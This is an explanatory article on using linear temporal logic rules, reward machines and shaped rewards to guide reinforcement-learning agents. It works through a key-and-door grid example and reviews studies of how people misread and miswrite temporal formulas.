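# Temporal-logic rules and shaped rewards in reinforcement learning

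## Learning from reward, and rules about time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later, without being shown the right action. The method's successes include game playing, robot control and autonomous driving. A long-standing weakness is that an agent with no initial knowledge of its task can discover which behaviour is rewarded only by chance. If the reward comes only after a long and exact sequence of actions, the agent may never find it. A person who knows the task could often help with one sentence, such as "get the key, then go to the door". Temporal logic is a formal language for sentences like this, which describe what happens and in what order. A program can turn such sentences into extra rewards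 that lead the agent towards its goal.

### Policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, list its five usual parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent usually does not know the probabilities or the rewards in advance.

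A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1,000 received 100 steps ahead counts for about 366 if γ = 0.99 and for the full 1,000 if γ = 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

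Most of what follows uses an example from *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), in which an agent moves around a grid with walls, a key, a locked red door and some squares covered in nails. The agent moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. It picks up the key automatically when it walks onto the key's square, and it can enter the door's square only if it has the key. Every ordinary step earns −1, a step onto nails earns −10, and reaching the door with the key earns +1,000 and ends the episode.

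In the experiments γ is 1, so the return is a plain sum. A route of 40 steps that touches no nails has a return of 1,000 − 39 = 961. A step on nails lowers the return by 9 more than an ordinary step, so the agent does better to take eight extra steps around a single nail square than to cross it, but worse if the detour takes ten. The best policy in this grid therefore does not always avoid nails, although most people would tell the agent to avoid them.

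The state has to record both the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The square in front of the door is worth close to 1,000 points to an agent with the key and is worthless to one without it, so a model that recorded only position would not be Markov.

### Why a distant reward teaches so little

The +1,000 reward is sparse. The agent receives it only after a long correct sequence of actions, so random exploration rarely finds it. Until the agent has reached the door once, it receives only −1s and the occasional −10. It can learn from these that nails are bad, but not whether a step takes it towards the key or away from it.

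The first success does not end the trouble. Q-learning, one of the most common learning methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, as Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. When the agent reaches the door for the first time, the 1,000 enters only the estimate for the very last step. The step before that one can profit from it only when the agent passes that way again, and so on backwards, so that in the plainest version of the method the good news travels towards the start by about one step per visit. Yu and colleagues put the usual cost at millions of interactions, even for relatively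 simple problems.

Systematic exploration can still fail to reach a distant goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues also randomly generated ten harder maps, each a row of four rooms of 25 by 25 squares, with a door between neighbouring rooms and the red door at the far end. Each space in a room had a one-in-nine chance of being nails, and the same chance of being a wall or of being a hole. Falling into a hole loses 1,000 points and ends the episode. Their baseline was R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every untried action as if it gave the highest possible reward, so it keeps heading for the nearest unexplored spot. R-MAX never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps, about twenty for every square on the map.

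### Propositions, traces and four operators

To tell the agent about the key, a person needs a vocabulary that both of them can use. Its units are propositions, statements about the current step that are true or false. In the grid, at(key) is true when the agent stands on the key's square, at(door) when it stands on the door's, and at(nail), to shorten the notation a little, when it stands on any square with nails. A program, the labelling function, looks at each state and returns the propositions that are true there. Run over a whole episode, it produces a trace, the sequence of true propositions. Here is a short one, with six steps that count from 0:

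| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | at(nail) | none | at(key) | none | at(door) |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about traces. Its formulas combine propositions with the connectives NOT, AND and OR and temporal operators, four of which matter here.

| Formula | Meaning in the grid | On the trace above |
|---|---|---|
| NEXT at(nail) | One step from now the agent is on nails. | True, because of step 1 |
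| EVENTUALLY at(key) | Now or later the agent is at the key. | True, because of step 3 |
| ALWAYS NOT at(nail) | From now on the agent is never on nails. | False, because of step 1 |
| (NOT at(door)) UNTIL at(key) | The agent gets to the key, and before that it is never at the door. | True: the key comes at step 3, and steps 0 to 2 are free of the door |

NEXT and UNTIL are enough to define the other two operators, so only they need exact truth conditions. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives these conditions for a trace whose steps run from 0 to *last*. Let φ and ψ be any formulas.

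- NEXT φ is true at step i exactly when i < *last* and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ UNTIL ψ is true at step i exactly when there is some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

EVENTUALLY φ is short for *true* UNTIL φ, and ALWAYS φ is short for NOT EVENTUALLY NOT φ. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at step 0.

UNTIL differs from the everyday English word in two ways. First, the awaited event has to happen, so an agent that touches neither key nor door makes the last formula in the table false, even though it has done nothing out of order. Second, φ has to hold only before step j, so if ψ is true immediately, φ never has to be true.

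Operators can stand inside one another, and most useful rules need this. Toro Icarte and colleagues write "get the key and then go to the door" as

EVENTUALLY (at(key) AND NEXT EVENTUALLY at(door)).

On the trace above, the bracketed part of the formula is true at step 3, because the agent is at the key and visits the door at step 4 or later. The simpler formula EVENTUALLY at(key) AND EVENTUALLY at(door) would not enforce the order, since visiting the two in either order satisfies it. The NEXT operator requires the door visit to come strictly after the key visit.

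### What changes when the trace ends

In its original form, LTL describes infinite traces, and some work on reinforcement learning uses this form, including *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). Most episodes end, however. LTLf, the version for finite traces, has the same syntax, and the truth conditions above are for LTLf. The conditions for infinite traces are the same but without any mention of *last*. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) adopts LTLf because it suits tasks with a finite horizon. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the term LTL, but they also evaluate formulas on the finite sequence of states the agent visits in an episode.

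At the last step of a finite trace there is no next step, so NEXT at(key) and NEXT NOT at(key) are both false there. Expressing "if there is a next step, φ holds in it" requires a separate operator, weak next, which *Time to Reason* (2026) defines as NEXT φ OR NOT NEXT *true*. The clause NOT NEXT *true* holds only at the last step.

Formulas about repetition can change meaning when traces are finite. For a cleaning robot on an infinite trace, ALWAYS EVENTUALLY at(charger) means that the robot keeps returning to its charger forever. On a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the robot is at the charger at the last step, because that step too must have a charger visit at or after it, and nothing comes after. EVENTUALLY ALWAYS at(charger) has the same meaning on a finite trace. Conditional rules such as "always, if the battery is low, then eventually the robot is at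 the charger" remain useful on both finite and infinite traces.

LTLf also cannot express some conditions. De Giacomo and Vardi show that it cannot distinguish even counts from odd ones, so no LTLf formula means "the agent reaches the key after an even number of steps". This limit matters little for advice about keys and nails.

### Goals, advice and facts

People use these formulas for three different jobs, and the notation does not show which job a formula has.

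A rule can define the goal. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, describe a robot that earns 100 points for seeing that its patient takes medication after lunch. Whether the robot has earned the points depends on what happened earlier in the day, so an ordinary MDP reward, which sees only the current step, cannot express the task. Their formula can:

EVENTUALLY medication AND ((NOT medication) UNTIL lunch).

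Under the truth condition for UNTIL, a patient who takes the pill at the same step as lunch also satisfies the rule, because the rule bans medication only at the steps before lunch. The doctor would have to confirm whether this was intended, but we need the exact definition to notice the possibility.

A rule can also describe a wise way to pursue a goal that the reward already defines, as ALWAYS NOT at(nail) does. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such a rule advice, meaning a recommendation that may be suboptimal, may not apply everywhere, and may contain errors. The nail rule fits this description because a ten-step detour obeys it but loses a point.

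Finally, a rule can state how the environment works, whatever the agent does. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to write the preconditions and effects of actions in LTLf. With one more proposition, has(key), the lock in the grid becomes

ALWAYS (if NEXT at(door), then has(key)):

whenever the agent is about to be at the door, it holds the key. The converse fact, that an agent with the key *can* enter, has no such formula. A formula in linear temporal logic describes the run that takes place and not the runs that were possible.

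Whether a rule is a goal, a piece of advice or a statement of fact determines what a violation means. If an episode breaks a goal rule, the agent has failed to earn the reward. If it breaks a piece of advice, the agent may have done something foolish or found something better. If it breaks a statement of fact, either the statement or the labelling function is wrong. The formula (NOT at(door)) UNTIL at(key) shows how easily these roles can be confused. It could serve as a goal. As advice, it adds nothing in this grid, because the lock already enforces the order. As a statement of fact, it is false, because an agent that never finds the key breaks it. Adding "OR ALWAYS NOT at(door)" makes it true.

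### Paying for progress

The other tool is the shaped reward, which is the original reward plus an extra term meant to guide learning. In the grid, a designer might add a bonus for picking up the key, so the agent learns something from episodes where it never reaches the door.

Extra rewards can lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior. Suppose the designer gives the agent 5 points each time it steps onto the square in front of the door while holding the key. Walking back and forth then earns 5 − 2 = 3 points for every two steps, which in a long enough episode adds up to more than the agent would earn by going in. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential, a function that assigns a single score to each state.

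A rule that defines a goal is judged only once for a whole trace, so a reward of 100 for satisfying it is just as sparse as the reward at the door. Camacho and colleagues found this to be a practical obstacle for planning programs that look only a few steps ahead. Shaping adds earlier rewards, but someone has to decide what counts as progress, and in a large task that is guesswork. A temporal rule partly defines progress because it divides the task into stages. For example, "key, then door" has a stage before the key and a stage after it. A program can build an automaton, a small machine that tracks the current stage, and attach the extra rewards to its transitions.

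In the grid, the rule only cuts one long search into two shorter ones. Within each stage, every square still looks the same to the agent unless the designer also adds some measure of distance. Rules can also be used without adding reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and use their formulas to choose which unexplored part of the grid the agent should try next.

### Where the ideas come from

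The wish to instruct a learning program in sentences is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. At a symposium in England in 1958, John McCarthy presented the advice taker, a proposed program that people could improve just by making statements to it. McCarthy (1960) argued in *Programs with Common Sense* that a program can learn only what it can be told. He also listed "concepts of partial success" among the needs of an intelligent machine, because on hard problems "decisive successes or failures come too infrequently", which is a fair description of sparse reward.

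McCarthy's worked example, a trip from a desk to the airport, uses a relation called *at* and assumes that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The first public response to the idea of telling a machine what one knows came in the discussion after the talk, when the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this premise was false. If *at* means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", one could chain neighbourhoods together until everything was at everything else.

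Temporal logic entered computing through program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove programs correct, including those that should never halt, such as operating systems, which is why the traces are infinite. The paper has two basic operators, F for EVENTUALLY and G for ALWAYS, and does not include NEXT or UNTIL among them. A typical specification is that whenever a user requests a resource, the system eventually grants it. Researchers in automated planning later adopted the logic to describe goals that extend through time, and they used finite traces because plans end.

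Reinforcement learning agents began to receive advice in the 1990s. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer write suggestions in a simple programming language while the agent was learning. The agent then refined the advice through experience, and good advice raised its expected reward no matter when in training it was given. In the same decade, several groups experimented with intermediate rewards, which they called shaping. Najar and Chetouani cite Gullapalli and Barto (1992), Singh (1992), and Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) as examples.

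Maclin and Shavlik's language consisted of if-then rules and loops that recommend particular actions, such as moving left in a given situation. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that it is unclear how to write even "eventually get the key" in that form, because the person giving the advice knows that the key matters but may not know which way the agent should turn.

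## Choosing what the rules can mention, and writing them

A person who knows that the key matters can express this in a formula only if the vocabulary has a proposition for the key. They therefore have to choose the vocabulary before writing any rules, and that choice limits what all the rules can express.

### Picking the propositions

The grid shows the problem with leaving out a proposition. On Toro Icarte and colleagues' harder maps, holes carry a far larger penalty than nails. If the designer supplies only at(key), at(door) and at(nail), the trace records "none" both for a step into a hole and for a step onto bare floor. Two episodes with the same trace satisfy exactly the same formulas, so no rule over these three propositions, however long, can express a warning about holes. The nail rule may even do harm, since an agent can obey it by detouring around nails into a hole. Adding at(hole)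 to the vocabulary lets the designer express the warning in one short formula.

A formula can sometimes use the agent's history in place of a missing proposition. Without has(key), it can still refer to whether the agent has been at the key's square. The two are equivalent here because the agent picks up the key automatically and cannot drop it. If it could drop the key, the designer would need has(key).

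Adding every conceivable proposition is impractical, because each one needs a program that computes it correctly, and n propositions allow 2ⁿ different entries at each step (8 for three propositions, 1,024 for ten). A sensible test is to look for pairs of situations in which the agent should behave differently and check that the vocabulary distinguishes them.

The labelling function can take a state, an action and the next state as input, as in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), so a proposition can also describe an event, such as "the robot has just dug up gold". In the grid, the function only compares coordinates, but a self-driving car needs a camera and a classifier to determine whether "the light is red" is true.

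A person can also write rules about things the agent does not perceive. *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical hospital where a human guard knows people's security clearance and a robot guard does not. The human can still impose the rule "do not check people with high clearance" through a restraining bolt, a separate module that observes the world through its own features and gives the agent extra reward when the agent's behaviour satisfies a formula. The robot can follow the rule only as far as its own sensors let it guess who has high clearance.

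### Objects and numbers

A proposition hides its own definition. Someone who reads at(key) in a formula cannot see how close to the key counts as "at", because the answer is in the code of the labelling function. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that this makes rules harder to interpret, invites errors and ties the code to one task. In their example a warehouse robot has to come within a distance r of a box, and the box must have the right ID and weigh less than 10. In LTLf this would be one proposition plus some code that measures the distance and looks the box up in an inventory. Their language puts the whole condition into the formula:

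(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² AND id = "H123" AND weight < 10.

The language, linear temporal logic modulo theories, replaces propositions with formulas of first-order logic, which can contain numbers, names, functions and the phrases "for every" and "there is". A background theory, such as arithmetic on real numbers, defines what the symbols mean. At each step, a general-purpose program called a solver checks whether these formulas are true, instead of a hand-written labelling function. The user can send the robot to another box by changing the formula, without changing the code.

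In full, the language is undecidable, which means that no program can settle for every formula whether any trace satisfies it. Part of the trouble comes from an operator that refers to a variable's value at the next step. Olivieri and colleagues drop this operator, so that each first-order condition concerns a single step. They can then replace every condition with a letter. "Stay within the limits, reach A, then reach B" becomes

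ALWAYS p₁ AND EVENTUALLY (p₂ AND EVENTUALLY p₃),

which is an ordinary LTLf formula, and the solver supplies the truth of p₁, p₂ and p₃ at every step.

The temporal part of the language is therefore no more expressive than LTLf, and the only benefit is that the conditions are easier to write. The restriction also prevents formulas from comparing a quantity with its value one step earlier, as in "the robot is closer to the shelf than before". Olivieri and colleagues argue that reward specifications do not need such comparisons. That seems doubtful for shaped rewards, since getting closer is an obvious thing to reward, although a designer can still make the comparison by storing the previous distance as an extra variable.

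They tested the language on a simulated car in a car park, with four tasks and 20 training runs for each method. The plain learner failed completely on the harder tasks. The best method combined two ways of reusing experience. One replays each step as if the agent had been at a different stage of the rule, and the other treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. On one of the hardest tasks, only the combination learned a successful policy. All the methods used the same first-order rules, so the experiment compares learning methods and doesn't test whether people write better rules in this language. The solver also needs the values of x, y, the ID and the weight, and if a camera has to estimate them, the labels can still be wrong.

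### When the labels are unreliable

Li and colleagues study how wrong labels affect a reward machine, an automaton that gives a reward on each transition. In their smallest example, a robot earns 1 point for digging up gold and bringing it to a depot. The robot cannot tell gold from iron pyrite and, for each square, has only a probability that it holds gold.

The simplest approach is to round, so that any square with at least a 0.5 probability of being gold counts as gold. One pyrite square has a 0.6 probability of being gold. The robot digs there, the machine moves on to the stage "has gold", and the robot carries worthless pyrite to the depot.

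Keeping the probabilities and updating them after every dig can also go wrong. If a square has a 0.3 probability of holding gold, one dig raises the robot's belief that it has dug up gold to 0.3, two digs raise it to 0.51, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 97% after ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the square either holds gold or does not, and digging again doesn't change that. The calculation treats errors on repeated digs as independent when they are the same error. In the experiments, robots that used it dug in the same places over and over.

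Li and colleagues address this problem by predicting the machine's stage directly from the whole history. In the gold example, this amounts to counting only the first dig at each square, and the robot learns to try several squares before going to the depot.

Larger tests, with eight runs for each method, led to stranger behaviour. In one, an agent with only a forward-facing camera had to drive through a junction with a traffic light. Under the rounding method, it learned to reverse through red lights, because it could not see the light while reversing and the chance of red was usually below 50%, so the method recorded no violation. In another, an agent had to leave a kitchen clean, and each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The method that treats errors as independent put the chance that a given chore had been done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98% after ten,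 so the agent wandered outside the kitchen until this estimate was close to 1. Rounding did well in the kitchen, partly by luck, because it treated every chore as undone, which sent the agent in to look.

Predicting the stage from the history worked about as well as having the true labels in every environment. A network with memory but no access to the reward machine made little progress in any of them. However, the predictor in the larger tests learned from 2,000 episodes with correct labels, and it works for only one reward machine, so a new rule needs a new predictor.

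Verma and colleagues respond to noise by penalizing uncertainty. Their version of the restraining bolt rounds probabilities at 0.5, but the agent receives a small penalty if a proposition that the rule relies on has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The penalty is usually smaller than the reward for satisfying the rule, so the agent usually still gains from an uncertain success.

They tested this on a 6-by-6 grid that the agent saw as an image, with −1.5 points per step and +100 for reaching the goal. One rule gave the same bonus for visiting either the top-right or the bottom-left corner, but not both. The classifier for the top-right corner worked perfectly, while the one for the bottom-left never gave a probability above 0.87, so a visit there always incurred the penalty. The trained agent went through the top-right corner and scored 78.42 points on average, out of a possible 92. The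 method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the rule was to clear the left column of bricks. After 2.8 million frames, the agent had not followed the rule, and the average reward was −240.

The penalty steers the agent to places where the rule-giver can see what it is doing, which helps with supervision. It does not help with confident mistakes, since a classifier that gives pyrite a 95% chance of being gold triggers no penalty. It also would not have stopped the reversing car, because a 40% chance of having run a red light rounds down to "no violation" and carries no penalty.

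### Five patterns

Most rules follow a few patterns. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) cites existing catalogues of them, including one that Menghi and colleagues drew from hundreds of robot missions described in ordinary language. Five patterns cover most of the rules for the grid and the cleaning robot. In the last column, semicolons separate the steps.

| Pattern | In English | Formula | A trace that breaks it |
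|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Get the key. | EVENTUALLY at(key) | none; at(nail); none |
| Reach in order | Get the key and later reach the door. | EVENTUALLY (at(key) AND NEXT EVENTUALLY at(door)) | none; at(key); none |
| Avoid | Never step on nails. | ALWAYS NOT at(nail) | none; at(nail); at(key) |
| Respond | Whenever the battery is low, go to the charger. | ALWAYS (if low(battery), then EVENTUALLY at(charger)) | low(battery); at(charger); low(battery) |
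| Fact about the environment | Once the agent has the key, it keeps it. | ALWAYS (if has(key), then WEAK NEXT has(key)) | none; has(key); none |

The trace for "respond" fails because no visit to the charger follows the second low battery. The fact about the key needs weak next, which is always true at the last step. With the ordinary NEXT, every step with the key would have to be followed by another step with the key, so no finite trace in which the agent holds the key could satisfy the formula. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave a formula with the same problem to participants, who missed the problem in seven answers.

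Facts also provide an easy way to test noisy labels. For example, in a grid where the agent cannot drop the key, the classifier has made a mistake if has(key) is true at one step and false at the next.

### Where translations go wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* began with a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it. Greenman and colleagues then collected questions and typical errors from 90 students, and used them to test two more groups of students and a group of researchers. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with three coloured lights. The first three rows of the table come from that work, and the other four from the later study of finite and infinite traces.

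| Who answered | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when describing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 22 and 18 students in two years of a course that uses LTLf | 21% and 25% | 16% and 16% |
| 24 researchers, most at a symposium on LTLf | 34% | 20% |
| 31 beginners, before any lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% |
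| 24 students in the same beginners' course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% |

Small differences between rows mean little because the groups did not all answer the same questions. Some of the symposium's researchers were also short of time. But every group did worse at writing, which reward designers have to do, than at reading.

**UNTIL and weak UNTIL.** Many people forget that UNTIL requires the awaited event to happen. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake when putting formulas into English. They had in mind weak until, which is true if φ UNTIL ψ is true or if φ holds to the end. The difference matters a great deal early in training. For example, the advice "keep off the nails until you have the key" can be written as (NOT at(nail)) UNTIL at(key). An untrained agent hardly ever finds the key, so almost every episode breaks this rule, and a penalty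 for breaking it teaches the agent nothing about nails. With weak until, the agent breaks the rule only if it steps on nails before reaching the key.

The word "then" means "at some later time" in "get the key, then go to the door", but it has nothing to do with time in "if the battery is low, then …". Someone who reads the first "then" as "immediately after" will write EVENTUALLY (at(key) AND NEXT at(door)), which the agent can satisfy only if the key lies right beside the door. Two of the students and two of the researchers left out the delay and wrote "x AND y" for "x and then y", which for the key and the door would require the agent to stand on two squares at once.

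The most common error in written formulas was **a missing ALWAYS**. A formula with no temporal operator in front applies only to step 0, so "If at(key), then EVENTUALLY at(door)" is true of every episode that starts away from the key, whatever the agent does afterwards. Language models also leave out operators. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists 18 missing temporal operators among the errors in the models' failed translations.

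**"Exactly once".** For "the agent visits the key exactly once", people often write

EVENTUALLY (at(key) AND NEXT ALWAYS NOT at(key)).

An agent that visits the key five times and then leaves satisfies this, because the part in brackets is true at the fifth visit. The formula has to rule out earlier visits as well. Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, give the correct pattern, which for the key is

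(NOT at(key)) UNTIL (at(key) AND NEXT ALWAYS NOT at(key)).

On finite traces, NEXT should again be weak, in case the only visit comes at the last step. In the later study of finite and infinite traces, 14 people made this mistake, including some researchers at the symposium. It also appears in Verma and colleagues' work on noisy restraining bolts. Their formula for visiting the top-right corner "only once" allows any number of visits as long as the agent leaves the corner after the last one, although their agents had little reason to go back because they lost 1.5 points at every step.

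A conditional rule is true whenever its condition never arises. An agent that never touches the key satisfies ALWAYS (if at(key), then EVENTUALLY at(door)). If the agent loses points for breaking the rule, its safest policy is to stay away from the key, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted. Adding "AND EVENTUALLY at(key)" fixes this by requiring the agent to reach the key. Researchers in program verification have built vacuity checks to detect formulas that are true in this empty way. Greenman and colleagues warn that a formula can pass these checks and still be wrong if its author misunderstood the logic.

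### Checking a finished rule

Even a correct translation may permit behaviour that its author would reject, so someone has to work out what the rule allows. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL in which formulas compare numbers and operators carry time limits. Their 62 participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team's movements. They had to say whether every path that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such path would lose, or whether no path could obey the rules.

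Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants usually judged valid rule sets correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning path and stopped looking. It is easy to make the same mistake with ALWAYS NOT at(nail) by picturing the agent walking carefully to the door and forgetting that an agent that never moves also obeys the rule.

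Turning the formulas into English or decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable for humans, and none had tested this on people.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from practice with examples. The study gave 55 people a similar task with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group just answered and got 62% right. Another had to draw example paths before answering and got 66%. A third also had a program that checked whether its paths obeyed the rules, and got 67%.

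*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes ASQ-IT, an interface in which people build LTLf queries and get back matching video clips of an agent's behaviour. People without training in logic did well at both reading and writing these queries, though some found the system hard at first, and some said it was clear only while the queries stayed simple. The task was also easier than approving a rule, because a person can understand a query by picturing one clip that matches it, but to approve a rule they have to consider everything it allows.

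Software can do part of that work by generating the examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns dangerous traffic situations into formulas, describes a tool that generates behaviours satisfying a draft formula. The person writing the formula can then spot behaviours that do not fit and revise it. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but they did not run a controlled test. Prasad and colleagues try to prevent errors earlier with an automated tutor that adapts its exercises to each learner's misconceptions. Neither tool can make up for a gap in the vocabulary. If the designer left out at(hole), no example trace will show the agent falling into a hole.

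## Turning a rule into a machine that tracks progress

Suppose the designer of the key-and-door grid adds a 100-point bonus for reaching the door without touching any nails. In two different episodes, the agent can reach the square in front of the door in the same state, holding the key, but having stepped on nails in only one of them. The last step then earns 1,000 points in that episode and 1,100 in the other. The reward depends on earlier steps, as it did for the medication robot, so the grid with this bonus is not an MDP.

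The best action now depends on the agent's past as well as its current state, so a policy based on the state alone can't be right in every case. If an agent with a clean record steps on nails, it loses the bonus as well as the usual 9 points, so it should accept a detour of up to 108 extra steps to avoid them. An agent that has already touched nails should still accept only eight.

Adding the whole history to the state would fix the model, but 40 moves in four directions allow about 10²⁴ histories. This bonus depends on only one extra fact, whether the agent has touched nails yet. An automaton records just the part of the history that the rule requires.

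### Compiling two rules by hand

Camacho and colleagues define a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) by five parts: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives one next state for each state and letter, an initial state q₀, and a set of accepting states. Here a letter is the set of propositions that are true at one step. The automaton reads a trace letter by letter and accepts it if the last letter leads to an accepting state.

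One way to build such a machine is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. This technique is called LTL progression, and *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) traces it to Bacchus and Kabanza (2000). Each different remaining requirement becomes a state of the machine.

The formula EVENTUALLY (at(key) AND NEXT EVENTUALLY at(door)) requires the agent to visit the key and then, at a later step, the door. Until the agent reaches the key, the whole formula remains to be satisfied. Once it does, the rest of the trace can succeed either by visiting the door or by satisfying the original formula from the beginning. The second option also requires a door visit, so the remainder simplifies to EVENTUALLY at(door). When the agent then reaches the door, the formula is satisfied.

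For ALWAYS NOT at(nail), a step off the nails leaves the same formula, and a step on nails leaves one that nothing can satisfy.

| State | What the rest of the trace has to do | Way out | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (initial) | Reach the key and later the door | at(key) leads to u₁ | No |
| u₁ | Reach the door | at(door) leads to u₂ | No |
| u₂ | Nothing | None | Yes |
| v₀ (initial) | Stay off the nails | at(nail) leads to v₁ | Yes |
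| v₁ | Something impossible | None | No |

The state v₀ is accepting because an episode that ends there has broken nothing. Here are both machines on the six-step trace from the first section:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | at(nail) | none | at(key) | none | at(door) |
| Key-then-door machine | u₀ | u₀ | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₂ |
| Nail machine | v₀ | v₁ | v₁ | v₁ | v₁ | v₁ |

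The first machine accepts, but the second rejects because the nail at step 1 moved it to v₁, a dead end from which it cannot accept whatever the agent does afterwards.

This kind of dead end depends only on the formula, because the automaton is built from the formula and contains no map of the grid. If the agent falls into a hole before it finds the key, the episode ends and the rule has failed, but the first machine stops in u₀, a state that still has a path to success.

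### Running the grid and the machines together

The product joins the environment and the automaton into one model. Its states are pairs (s, q), and its transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function. The next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, so the product is an MDP. The bonus now has a simple description, 100 points for entering the door while the nail machine is in v₀. A policy for the product chooses an action for each pair (s, q), so in the original grid it is a policy with a small memory.

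Toro Icarte and colleagues' larger version of the example grid has 25 × 50 = 1,250 positions. One machine has three states and the other has two, so the product has 1,250 × 3 × 2 = 7,500 states. It doesn't need a separate variable for whether the agent has the key, because the agent has it exactly when the first machine has left u₀. At most about 5,000 of these states can occur, because the first machine enters u₂ only at the door, where the episode ends.

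A program doesn't have to construct all these states in advance. It can update the environment and the automaton separately and join their states as it goes, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Camacho and colleagues wanted to use existing planning programs unchanged, so they wrote the automata into the problem description. They split each original step into three: act, update the automata, and collect the reward. To keep the discounting the same, they replaced γ with its cube root.

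### How large the machine can get

The product grows in proportion to the automaton, but in the worst case, an LTLf formula needs a DFA whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

The two exponentials come from two stages of the usual translation. The first stage builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once and accepts if any of them is accepting. Each state corresponds to a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, so n subformulas give at most 2ⁿ states. The second stage makes the automaton deterministic by creating one state for each set of nondeterministic states that can occur together. With five subformulas, the first stage produces at most 2⁵ = 32 states and the second at most 2³², which is over four billion.

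For the cleaning robot, the rule "ten steps before the end, the robot was at the charger" is a worst case for the second stage. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 12 states, because it can guess when the end is ten steps away and count down. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to store the last eleven charger readings in case the episode is about to stop, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

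Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, point to translation tools that work well in practice. But in 2026 Brindise and colleagues still count automaton construction as a serious computational hurdle, and observe that practical examples usually stick to simple tasks. The two views are compatible because the five patterns in the previous section compile to two or three states each, and construction becomes difficult when a designer combines many rules or counts steps.

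Brindise and colleagues track progress without an automaton. Their program splits the formula into its parts and marks each part true, false or open after every step. For "collect key A and collect key B", the record shows which key the agent collected first. The method can leave a part open even when its truth value is already determined. For example, "φ and not φ" is always false, but it stays open as long as φ does. The paper includes a prototype and worked examples but no training runs, so it is unknown whether the extra detail helps an agent learn.

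### Why several small machines

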